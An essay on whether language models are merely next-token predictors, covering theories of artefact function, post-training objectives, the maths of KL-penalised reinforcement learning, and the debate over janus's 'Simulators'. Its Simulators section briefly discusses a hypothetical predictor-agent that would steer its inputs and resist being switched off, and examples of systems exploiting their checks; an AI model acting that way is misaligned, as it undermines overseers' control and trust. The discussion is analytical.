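The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, in *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024), considers a model that completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong". In an important sense, Shanahan writes, the user has asked which words are likely to follow that phrase in the public body of English text. Shanahan says of predicting tokens that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does", even though models can solve reasoning problems they have never seen, which may suggest that they do more. Defining a language model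 by token prediction is still common. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls a language model a machine that predicts the next token, and treats getting it to do specific tasks as a separate craft, "harness engineering".

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that models predict tokens but object to the word "just". Their main argument is that people who use it have stopped a reduction halfway and need a reason for stopping there:

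1. A language model produces tokens entirely by doing arithmetic on arrays of numbers.
2. If the lower-level description were always the right one, the model would be just a number cruncher, and we should not even say that it predicts tokens.
3. People who call it a next-token predictor don't want to go that far.
4. What entitles them to stop is design history. Developers adjusted the arithmetic until it predicted tokens well, so predicting tokens is what the arithmetic is for.
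5. Developers then train most models further, to answer questions, give advice or write medical reports.
6. By the same reasoning, those models are question answerers and advisers as well as next-token predictors.

The fourth premise does most of the work, and the paper supports it with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. Children started playing with it, and the manufacturer then added colours and moulds to make it a better toy, so today it is a toy. WD-40 began as a spray for displacing water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company seems to have left the basic formula largely alone, so Grzankowski and colleagues hold that it is still just a water displacer that happens to lubricate well. Use alone doesn't change what a thing is for, on this account, but use followed by redesign does. Post-training puts language models on the side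 of Play-Doh. (The paper adds a second argument, from an analogy with the gene's-eye view of evolution.)

A reductionist who rejects the fourth premise could still have a reason to describe the model only in terms of tokens, because a finished model exchanges tokens with the software around it however it was trained. But the reductionist would then be adopting the function view, which has no standard for calling a prediction bad.

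Shanahan also doubts that later training changes much. Suppose a base model is equally likely to complete "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an obscenity, because the public is divided about this imaginary politician. After training on the preferences of raters who favour neutrality, it completes the sentence with "well-known politician". Shanahan thinks the model still produces likely words, but now from among those that users and raters would approve of. He then imagines raters training a network from scratch by rewarding the occasional meaningful fragment in a stream of random tokens. Given an extremely long time, they would produce a network as capable as an ordinary language model, which suggests that the finished model matters more than how it was trained.

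That thought experiment shows that different histories can produce similar abilities. It doesn't show that the two models have the same function, which someone who relies on design history would deny. The description of the Frump case also mentions raters' approval, and raters approve of answers partly because they are correct and useful. Under that description, what people write is no longer the only standard for the model. Stephen Downes (an education blogger, not the philosopher who wrote with Grzankowski) summarises a chess example by Garrin McGoldrick that illustrates the difference. One program predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. Another chooses the move most likely to win, having learned partly from games it generated itself. Both output a next move, but it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor.

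In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan denies having meant "just" as a claim about what models ultimately are, and would now say that tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction instead of "reduced to" it. The note also distinguishes the "bare-bones" model from the chat system that developers build around it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) shows why this distinction matters with the example of GeneGPT, which connects a language model to online genetics databases. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a test of questions about genes, while models without such tools scored at most 0.44. As with a model that calls a calculator, "it answers questions about genes" describes the whole system and not the network alone.

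The two descriptions may be compatible. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that predicting text of every kind is a very general objective that includes many tasks, such as arithmetic. This is right about what a model can learn, but it doesn't establish that the model's errors should be judged by the user's standard.

Saying that a model "just" predicts the next token can also suggest that its mechanism must be shallow. The blogger Scott Alexander answers this in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) with an example of literal next-token prediction, in which Claude works out where a line of text will break. Researchers at Anthropic found that the model represents the relevant quantities as positions along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. The example shows that "predicts the next token" describes very little of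 what happens inside the model. But the finding is about the algorithm, so it doesn't settle whether prediction or the tasks belong at the top level.

### Where a function comes from

The different verdicts on Play-Doh and WD-40 depend on a theory of what gives a thing its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* reports a standard definition on which artefacts are things people make intentionally for some purpose, and it is natural to add that the maker's purpose is the function. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, objects that makers often discover a use by accident, as with Teflon, which came from a failed attempt to make a refrigerant.

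If the user's purpose determines a thing's function instead, WD-40 is a lubricant whenever someone sprays it on a hinge. Eaton rejects this too, because a theory of function has to separate what a thing is supposed to do from what someone happens to do with it. Otherwise a fire extinguisher that has hung unused for years would have no function, and one that failed in a fire would not count as malfunctioning.

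Eaton prefers the selected-effects theory, under which the heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. With artefacts, people do the selecting when they notice that something performs well and make more of it for that reason.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea uses a related notion, the task function, to identify which of a system's outputs count as successes. An outcome is a task function if the system produces it across a range of inputs and conditions, and if evolution, learning from feedback or the survival of the organism has stabilised it. Deliberate design can substitute for stabilisation. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but they kept the habit because those things were usually flies, so their task is to catch flies.

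These theories give different answers about language models:

| Source of function | Base model | Post-trained assistant | A use nobody trained for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's intention | Predicting text, and serving as the basis for an assistant | Helping users | Counts if the developers meant the model to be general-purpose |
| User's purpose | Whatever the user wants from it | Whatever the user wants from it | Counts at once |
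| Selected effects | Predicting text | Also giving the kinds of response that training favoured | Counts once developers keep or adjust the model because of it |
| Task functions | Predicting text | Also giving appropriate responses | Counts if the model does it reliably and learning or design explains why |

The selected-effects theory casts doubt on the verdict about WD-40. If the company keeps making it partly because people buy it for squeaky hinges, then lubricating hinges helps explain why the product still exists, even though nobody changed the formula. Similarly, a developer might keep a model in service because customers find it good at drafting contracts, which nobody trained it to do. Drafting contracts would then become one of the model's functions, even though its weights hadn't changed. Grzankowski and colleagues set a stricter condition, but their examples don't show that it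 is the right one. Redesign also comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a found stone that someone uses as a hammer. Each blow makes the stone rounder, and it is hard to say when it first counts as modified. It would be similarly hard to say whether training a model on a few dozen examples about contracts counts as redesign.

Shea's account seems to distinguish clearly between base models and assistants. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* argues that pretraining reinforces "Warsaw" because the word is likely, and would reinforce it just as much if it were false. When raters mark down a false answer, its falsity helps to explain why the model stops giving it. The paper therefore questions how Chen and colleagues (2023) scored an experiment on two models trained without such feedback. The experiment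 shifted the models' internal states away from a city's true coordinates, which made the models name the wrong country more often. On the paper's argument, Chen and colleagues should have measured whether the answers became less probable as text rather than less true.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach a similar conclusion. They call next-token prediction a model's proximate function and hold that human feedback can add an ultimate function, such as stating facts correctly. A model can have that function and still often be wrong.

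The line between pretraining and training on human ratings is less sharp than these arguments suggest. People mostly write "Warsaw" because Warsaw is the capital of Poland, so the truth also helps to explain what pretraining reinforces. And raters sometimes approve of a false answer that convinces them. Both stages reinforce what people wrote or approved, and truth matters only as far as it guided them. However, developers can ask raters to judge whether an answer is true, which nobody asked of everyone who wrote on the web.

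### Too many tasks, or only one

Users ask a chat assistant for recipes, proofs, consolation and bug fixes, and they keep inventing new requests. Listing all these tasks would explain no more than listing the learned function's input-output pairs.

The task also depends on the user's purpose. Suppose two people type the same unfinished sentence about Poland's capital, one to learn the fact and the other to study what people commonly believe. After the imaginary move to Kraków, "Warsaw" is wrong for the first and right for the second, although the network has done the same arithmetic on the same input. If the user's purpose determines the computational level, that level can change without any change in the model. A defender of this answer can say instead that training determines what the model is for, but may then have to say that one of these people is using it for something else.

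A prompt can set up a new task without changing the model's weights. In one of Shanahan's examples, the prompt maps "brink, brank" to "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" to "spluffy", then gives "crick, crack", and the most likely continuation is "cruck". Shanahan calls this pattern completion, and *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry* (2025) says that prompting "hijacks" next-word prediction to produce relevant information. On that description, the task is the user's and the model only predicts the next word.

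Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that examples in a prompt set a temporary standard of success. If the examples pair colour words with red, green and blue values, the next answer is right or wrong depending on whether it matches the colour. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as real learning, citing research that compares it to a round of training that doesn't change the weights. Their reply accounts for the standard, but less well for the function, because Shea's kind of learning requires feedback on what the system did, and nobody has told the model whether "cruck" was right.

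A better answer is that the model has one task, following instructions, and that the prompt is part of its input. Similarly, a pocket calculator computes one function f, with f(+, 3, 4) = 7 and f(×, 3, 4) = 12, and the operation key is part of the input. For a language model, let A(i, x) be the set of acceptable outputs when instruction i applies to material x. The model makes a mistake when its output falls outside that set. The two people asking about Poland can now get different answers by saying what they want. Instruction tuning also uses many kinds of request, so following a new kind can still be an instance of what training favoured.

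The set A of acceptable responses is more definite for some instructions than for others. For "convert 328 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit", A contains one value, apart from differences in wording. For "translate this letter", it contains many texts, and competent translators would agree about most of them. For "tell me what to do about my sister", nobody could say exactly which responses belong in A. Describing the model as doing the tasks users give it also isn't quite accurate, because developers train assistants to refuse some instructions, such as a request for help with building a bomb, and the refusals need a separate standard.

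The general description also explains less than the particular ones. "Because the user asked" is the same reason for every request, and the reason for multiplying by 9/5 is still the relation between the two temperature scales. The general description wouldn't have led anyone to expect GPT-4's trouble with uncommon cipher shifts, since the instructions were as clear as for common ones.

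## How later training changes the objective

The objective view is easiest to state for a base model, because its only training objective was to predict text. Developers of current assistants train the same weights on several objectives in turn, so "the training objective" no longer refers to a single quantity.

### Four objectives in turn

| Stage | What training increases | What counts as a failure |
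|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Probability of the next token in collected text | Giving a low probability to what people wrote |
| Instruction tuning | Probability of the tokens in chosen answers | Giving a low probability to the chosen answer |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Score from a reward function learned from people's judgements | Writing something raters would mark down |
| Reinforcement learning with checked solutions | Share of responses that pass an automatic check | Writing something that fails the check |

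Instruction tuning replaces the original target text, which was whatever people happened to write, with answers that someone chose as good, and reinforcement learning has no target text.

Real training runs are more complicated than the table. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on one of its open models, describes using reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in six domains, including mathematics and programming. The specialists then generate answers for the final model to imitate. A single stage of reinforcement learning follows, combining rewards for correct results and consistent language, a penalty for length, and scores from a model that grades answers against a list of criteria.

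Developers also alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The tests therefore help explain the released weights, even if what the tests measure isn't in any training formula.

### How much training each stage gets

Post-training took only about 0.2% of the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model in 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 chip-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of input the model could handle, and 5,000 for post-training. That share probably understates the role of reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek-V3 learned to reason partly by imitating the company's R1 models, and the 5,000 hours do not seem to include the training of R1. A year later, DeepSeek-V3.2's post-training budget was more than 10% of its pretraining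 budget.

The coding company Cursor built Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, 85% of the model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. Some of that 85% may have been more next-token prediction, since Cursor began training the previous version with continued pretraining.

The best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning seems to depend on the total budget. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), this share rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. That result is for a network of 20 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a commercial model.

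Each stage's share of training compute also depends on the unit. *Thomson* (2026), which reports compute by the method in the European Union's guidelines, estimates that chips ran at about 85% of capacity during continued pretraining but only about 35% during the first stage of reinforcement learning. A chip-hour of that reinforcement learning therefore involves less than half as many operations, so its share of compute is larger when measured in chip-hours than in operations.

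The companies with the strongest models disclose less. OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training. The research group Epoch AI had to estimate OpenAI's training compute from outside for *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. It calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* No breakdown by training stage seems to be public for the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

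### The best response to a penalised reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) analysed what a model would do if it maximised the penalised reward perfectly.

For a given prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the base model gives to a whole response x, q(x) the probability that the tuned model gives it, and r(x) its reward. Training tries to maximise

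J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − β D(q‖p).

The first term is the average reward. D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)) is the divergence of the tuned model from the base model, and β is the weight of the penalty. The optimum is

q\*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why this is the optimum, rearrange the formula to get

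r(x) = β ln(q\*(x)/p(x)) + β ln Z.

Putting this into J and collecting terms gives

J(q) = β ln Z − β D(q‖q\*).

Z doesn't depend on q, and a divergence is never negative, so J is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when q = q\*.

Consider a prompt with two possible responses. The base model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. A earns a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1. With a penalty weight of 1, the optimal probability of B is

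0.2e / (0.8 + 0.2e) ≈ 0.40.

With a weight of 0.1, e is replaced by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability of B rises to about 0.9998.

### Conditioned predictor or reward maximiser

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and the optimum as the posterior. On this reading, the tuned model still predicts text, but its predictions are conditioned on the text being of a kind that earns reward.

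Sampling from the base model and throwing some responses away would give the same probabilities without reinforcement learning. For a weight of 1, one would keep every B and about 37% of the As, since e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. B would then make up 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.37), or about 0.40, of the remaining responses. For a weight of 0.1, one would keep every B but only about one A in 22,000.

When the penalty weight is 1, "conditioned predictor" is the better description, because response A is still more likely even though it gets no reward, and only the base model's probabilities can explain that. At a weight of 0.1, "reward maximiser" describes the behaviour well, because anyone who knew the rewards could predict the response almost perfectly. Whether a model itself pursues reward is a separate question about its goals. Only the ratio of reward to penalty weight matters, so doubling every reward has the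 same effect as halving the weight.

Even with a low weight, the base model can still affect the result. If B consists of two correct solutions with base probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, both with a reward of 1, the first stays three times as likely as the second however small the weight is. Very rare responses also stay rare unless the reward is large enough. At a weight of 0.1, one unit of reward would raise a response's probability from one in a billion to only about one in 45,000.

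Korbak and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for tuning language models. Without a penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. They cite translation, summarising and dialogue systems that lost fluency and variety when trained to maximise reward. Other methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work well, so they credit the success to the matching rather than the pursuit of reward.

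This argument is weaker for models trained with a very small penalty or none. Anthropic used a weight of 0.001 in early work on human feedback, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics. When many solutions pass the same check, a model can maximise reward and still produce a variety of them, but without a penalty the objective doesn't favour keeping their original proportions.

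Training also stops before it reaches the optimum. This partly helps the Bayesian reading, because stopping early keeps the model closer to the base model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that explicit penalties often make little practical difference compared with stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. However, a model whose training stopped early need not match the formula for any penalty weight. For example, it may favour one of two equally good solutions because it happened to sample that one more often early in training.

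One small model seems to have departed a long way from simple conditioning. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained version consistently began its responses with "Alright", while the base model began in many different ways. When the researchers forced the base model to start with "Alright", its accuracy on 120 competition problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%. By Bayes' rule,

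P("Alright" | correct) / P("Alright") = P(correct | "Alright") / P(correct) ≈ 13.2 / 10.0.

Keeping only the base model's correct responses would therefore make this opening about 1.3 times as common, but reinforcement learning made it nearly universal. This estimate is rough because the model trained on different problems from those in the test. Even so, conditioning alone seems unlikely to have produced such uniform openings.

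### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only conditions the base model, the base model should already produce everything the trained model does, though perhaps rarely. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checked solutions. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The researchers also read the base model's reasoning on 25 problems it rarely solved from another test and found at least one valid solution for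 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' lead.

Average accuracy can rise while the range of solvable problems shrinks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems on any one attempt, so it solves each within 256 attempts about 92% of the time. If training raises that chance to 50% on the first problem and cuts it to 0.01% on the second, average accuracy rises from 1% to about 25%, but the model solves the second problem within 256 attempts only about 3% of the time.

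The training method helps explain why reinforcement learning might stay within the base model's range. In GRPO, a common version, the software samples a group of responses to each problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If one response in eight is right, it gets a score of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 and each of the others gets −0.125. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, point out that such a problem contributes nothing to learning from reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also credits pretraining on a lot of mathematics and code with supplying plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

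Training a model to select better steps can produce solutions that the base model would practically never have written. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes a similar argument, that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by making a model better at parts of a problem it can already solve. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others, it will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed about 36% of the time.

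In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested a simple case with three small models. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds 3 to the first digit, ignoring any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. After training on each operation separately, all three models performed both almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each.

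Reinforcement learning then did not improve two of the models, but the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached an average accuracy of 48%. Qu found that Gemma had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, so it had some reward to learn from. In another condition, Qwen3-1.7B first trained on 100 examples of combined operations. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy from 6% to 45% with one attempt, and from 18% to 48% with 64 attempts.

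Other experiments also found that reinforcement learning helped models combine skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) removed formulas of the form A/B + C, and longer ones built from them, from the reinforcement learning data for a number puzzle, but the model still learned to use them. The base model could already write such formulas, but very rarely did so for puzzles they would solve. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning produced new combinations only when the model had first learned the component skills. When a model had instead memorised combined tasks, reinforcement learning helped it solve few problems beyond those it could already solve within 32 attempts.

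A few worked solutions can supply successes that a model doesn't reach on its own. Cai and colleagues gave models worked solutions to a few problems at the edge of their ability before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning. This raised the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Because the worked solutions came from a teacher, the result is better evidence for combining teaching with reinforcement learning than for reinforcement learning alone. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model could gain new patterns of reasoning by imitating a stronger one.

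Zhang and colleagues tried to find where in a response the change occurs. They generated text with the base model, but wherever its preferred next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's token. These substitutions made up about 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. Making the base model's most likely responses even more likely, without a reward, did not consistently improve results on the same competition problems. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to change a few important token choices, which affect everything the base model generates afterwards.

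Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the base model can already do, so the question has no general answer. The evidence fits this view. The remaining disagreement is partly about how rare a success can be before we say that the model lacks the ability. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts clearly has an ability that training can bring out, but if one success in a million also counted, the word "ability" would be nearly useless to anyone who wants a problem solved. These studies used models much smaller than today's leading ones, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning adds when a company uses most of its compute for it.

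### Which stage sets the objective

A defender of the objective view could describe a model by the objective of its longest training stage. McCoy and colleagues gave roughly this reason for analysing GPT-4 as a text predictor, and it suits DeepSeek-V3. But most of the compute for Composer 2.5 came after the original pretraining. The length of a stage is also a poor measure of its influence, since a short period of instruction tuning can turn a model that continues exam papers into one that answers questions.

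Defining the objective by the latest training stage avoids having to compare how long each stage lasted, and it fits the fact that the last adjustments produced the weights now in use. However, the latest stage may be a small correction that explains little of what the model can do. This definition also wouldn't explain why o1, after training for reasoning, still did better when the right answer was likely text. Cursor uses reactions from real users as rewards and releases improved versions several times a day, so its model's latest stage may be only a few hours old.

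The most defensible account of a model's objective covers its whole training history. In their study of o1, McCoy and colleagues conclude that a complete teleological analysis has to include every type of optimisation that developers applied to a system. This makes the account less definite, because it needs a rule for combining the stages. The penalised-reward formula is such a rule for one ideal case, where p comes from the base model and r and β come from the later stage. No comparable formula covers a sequence of imitation, unpenalised rewards and early stopping.

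The objective is also closer to the user's task when later training is included. If training rewards correct arithmetic, GPT-4's answer of 457.6 is an error under the objective as well as for the user. The objective and the task still differ when the reward depends on only part of the task, as when a program passes every test in training but crashes on the user's files.

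## Language models as simulators and the assistant as a character

The 2022 essay *Simulators*, published under the pseudonym janus, proposed a way to distinguish the network from the characters in its text. The objective, function and task views all treat the network as the thing that acts. Yet a base model can produce a sermon in one document and a ransom note in the next, and it would be odd to attribute the aims of both the preacher and the kidnapper to the network. Later accounts of chat assistants as characters draw on the essay.

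### The rule and what it produces

janus had spent a long time generating text with GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, and thought that it fitted none of the kinds of AI that safety researchers had expected. It was not an agent, because it would argue for a policy in one document and against it in another. Nor was it an oracle, a system built to give true answers. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Janus' Simulators*, retells the story of a user who asked the model a question and got a poor answer. The user then asked how a super-smart AI would answer, and got a good one. The weights had not changed, but the text had, and a text about a brilliant machine is more likely to continue with a good answer.

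The essay gives such models a "simulation objective", which is optimal conditional prediction over the training distribution. Its solution is the ideal mapping that the objective view already relies on. janus's addition is to treat the sampling loop as a simulation. If s is the text so far, one step is

s → s + t, with the token t drawn from p(t | s).

janus compares p to the laws of physics, and s to the state of a world that those laws move forward.

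The simulator is the rule, p. Simulacra are what the rule produces when it runs, such as characters, conversations and weather reports. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on, has the same structure. A "glider" is a pattern of five cells that travels diagonally across the grid, and this motion is a property of the pattern, not of the rules. Similarly, we attribute a student's wrong exam answers to the student, not to the laws of physics that governed the movement of the pen. On this account, the question "Does GPT-3 know this?" has no single answer, because one character it simulates may know the fact and another may not.

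It isn't always clear where a simulacrum begins and ends. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus writes that simulacra are physically just strings of text, but that people use the word for the objects they pick out in the text. A simulated version of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky ends when the scene changes to one without the character, even if the text continues.

The essay's main claim about goals, the prediction orthogonality thesis, is that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any aims and any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. janus derives it from the older thesis that intelligence and goals can vary independently, together with the assumption that agents are predictable. For instance, a network that predicts chess games has to predict beginners' blunders as well as grandmasters' moves, and one that predicts a crime novel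 has to predict what both the detective and the murderer do.

The thesis is about what a predictor can do, not which characters a given prompt will produce. It also assumes that training succeeded and the network approximates the ideal mapping. Within those limits it seems correct, and it implies that a network writing a murderer's monologue is no evidence that the network itself has murderous aims.

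### Why a base model has no stake in easier text

One could reply that the network is an agent after all, and that its one goal is to predict text well. janus answers by asking how such an agent would behave. It would steer towards text that was easy to predict, try to become a better predictor and resist anyone who wanted to switch it off. The argument that pretraining doesn't produce such an agent runs as follows:

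1. Training favours steering future text only if it scores a network's outputs by their consequences.
2. In pretraining, the software doesn't add the network's outputs to the text. The next token is always the one the author wrote.
3. The network's output therefore affects the loss only through the accuracy of the current prediction.
4. So pretraining provides no incentive to make later text easier.

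In the earlier example, 70% of texts that begin "I wrote a" continue with "letter" and 30% with "book". Suppose the rest of the sentence has a loss of 1 nat after "letter" and 3 nats after "book". If the network's own choice of word determined what followed, it could cut its average loss on the rest from 1.6 nats to 1 by always choosing "letter". In pretraining, however, the author's word is "book" 30% of the time whatever the network predicts. Raising the probability of "letter" to 0.99 would leave the rest of the text as hard to predict as before and more than double the loss on this word.

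The argument needs a qualification because a transformer processing a later token can use calculations it made at earlier ones, and training adjusts those calculations to improve the later predictions. janus accepts that this may slightly reduce accuracy on the current token. But the earlier calculations only help the network predict the later text, which it can't change during training.

Adam Jermyn pointed out in reply to janus that a network might still generalise in a way that produced self-fulfilling prophecies, even though training didn't select for them. So the lack of a training incentive removes the main reason to expect a base model to steer its future inputs, without proving that none ever will.

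Reinforcement learning makes the second premise false, because it scores whole responses that the model wrote itself. If a model is rewarded for correct proofs, training encourages it to begin with an approach it can finish. janus gives a similar example from image generation, in which one network draws pictures and another is trained to tell them from real ones. One such system always drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands, which are hard to draw. This was possible because the first network controlled which pictures the second one judged.

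A predictor could acquire a similar incentive if its outputs affected its later training data. According to *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs*, with a tight enough feedback loop, training could favour calculations that lower the loss by changing the world, even if the model doesn't want anything. The argument for indifference therefore applies only to base models trained on a fixed body of text. It gives no reason to think that a current assistant, after extensive reinforcement learning, is indifferent to what its text leads to.

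### What the word "simulator" claims

Calling a base model a simulator could just restate its training objective, since sampling from the ideal probabilities produces text that is statistically like the training text. Nobody disputes this, but nothing about any actual network follows from it.

It could also describe the learned function run in a loop. The claim is then that the function generates text by a rule close enough to the regularities of human writing for characters and arguments to stay coherent over many pages. A badly trained network would not meet this description. Even a good one may meet it only for a while, because small errors accumulate and make the text less like anything a person would have written.

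A bolder claim is that the network predicts the next word by representing the people in a scene, including what they believe and where they are standing, and then simulating what happens next. The loss formula doesn't require this. The claim is a hypothesis about the network's algorithm, and only research on the network's internals could confirm it.

janus later wrote that predictors are simulators once one adds a sampling loop, which fits the description of the learned function. Defenders of the essay read it the same way. For them, the simulated world is the text, one step of the simulation adds one token, and how the network calculates the probabilities for that step is a separate question. janus also thought that the essay mostly said obvious things and that readers who found it controversial had misunderstood it.

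The essay contributed to the misunderstanding by describing training as an incentive to reverse-engineer the "physics" behind the text, which a reader could easily take to mean a model of the physical world. A commenter on a critique by Ryan Greenblatt blamed the essay's 47 uses of the word "physics", few of which make clear that it is a metaphor.

Jacob Andreas (2022) proposed, more specifically, that a language model infers the writer's beliefs and aims and uses them to predict what comes next. His proposal concerns the model's internal representations but leaves open whether the network simulates a whole scene over time. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) considered a more ambitious possibility, a model that predicts both the world and how developers collect text from it. Given a scientific paper dated 2040, such a model would have to estimate who or what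 will be writing papers by then, and might infer that an AI wrote it.

Shanahan and colleagues (2023) preferred to speak of role play, which lets people say that a character "wants" something without attributing the want to the network. In their example, a chat assistant playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object, and the user tries to guess it. If the user gives up, the assistant names an object that fits all its answers, but regenerating that reply may produce a different object. A human player would have chosen one at the start, whereas the text here leaves several possible until a reply names one. Similarly, a short prompt is compatible with many different characters, and each new sentence rules some of them out.

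### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

If a language model only simulates human writers, it may seem that it could never be more capable than they are. janus rejected that conclusion, and Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gave a simple argument against it. The web probably contains lists in which each entry is a number followed by its two prime factors, for example

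8633, 89, 97.

Whoever wrote the list could pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. The predictor receives 8633 first and has to find 89, which by the simplest method means trying up to 24 primes. A computer can multiply primes of several hundred digits almost instantly, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a reasonable time. Today's models can't do it either, and Yudkowsky doesn't suggest that they can, but a network that could would have a lower loss.

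Much ordinary text has the same property. A news report depends on what happened that day, and a paper's results section depends on how the experiment turned out. A person may spend an hour on a verse that the network must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Even mistakes can be harder to predict than to make. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce all their errors in a performance but needn't be prone to those errors herself.

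Yudkowsky concluded that these models are predictors and neither imitators nor simulators. A reviewer on LessWrong, the forum that published both essays, replied that his examples show only that the training task is prediction, while his conclusion is about the trained networks. The objection is fair, because the small networks that Raventós and colleagues trained on regression problems also had a clear objective, and some of them learned a different function from the one that minimised it.

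Other reviewers questioned the remark that predicting text is harder than being human. People also face tasks with no upper limit, so a task isn't harder than everything humans do just because no human could do it perfectly. Yudkowsky endorsed a milder reading, that a network can keep lowering its loss after it reaches human level, just as it could keep raising a chess score. The argument is sound on that reading. It is also compatible with calling the learned function a simulator of text, since 89 follows 8633 under the true probabilities for the list.

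It does affect who has the ability. The implied author of the list only multiplies, so if a model predicts 89, the network does the factoring, not the character. janus reports a real case of an ability that belongs to no character. Given only the text of a forum comment by the writer Gwern, GPT-4's base model assigned a probability of about 92% to Gwern being the author. For a comment by the researcher Beth Barnes, it assigned about 6% to Barnes. Gwern was an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on the site, but nobody in the text was trying to identify its author.

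### What the critics and defenders of *Simulators* disagree about

A comment on *LLMs Cannot Usefully Be Moral Patients* lists Oliver Habryka, Alex Turner, Barnes and Greenblatt among the critics of *Simulators*. Habryka doubted that a model solves a hard arithmetic or geography problem by simulating a person who is solving it. Habryka also thought the claim that a model continues text as the process that produced the text would have done was little more than a description of the training. It explains a model about as well as "it chooses moves likely to win" explains AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Turner objected that "it was simulating someone who would say that" is a poor explanation of why GPT-4 said something. Greenblatt would drop the word "simulator" and ask directly what the model would predict.

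Habryka also saw people draw false conclusions from the essay, such as that language models could never do better than humans at a task because they only simulate humans. Defenders replied that the essay doesn't imply this. Zack M. Davis agreed with the critics that language models probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward, but he thought the critics had missed the point. In his view, the essay described a kind of AI that earlier theory had left out, and it would have been just as valuable with a different word in the title.

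*You're Not a Simulation, 'Cause You're Hallucinating* describes a test for which the two ways of thinking seem to give different predictions. The prompts asked the model to review nonexistent films as fictional characters known for their honesty. If we think of the model as simulating an honest person, we would expect it to admit that it had never heard of the film. It wrote the reviews, as we would expect if we asked what text usually follows a film title and a reviewer's name.

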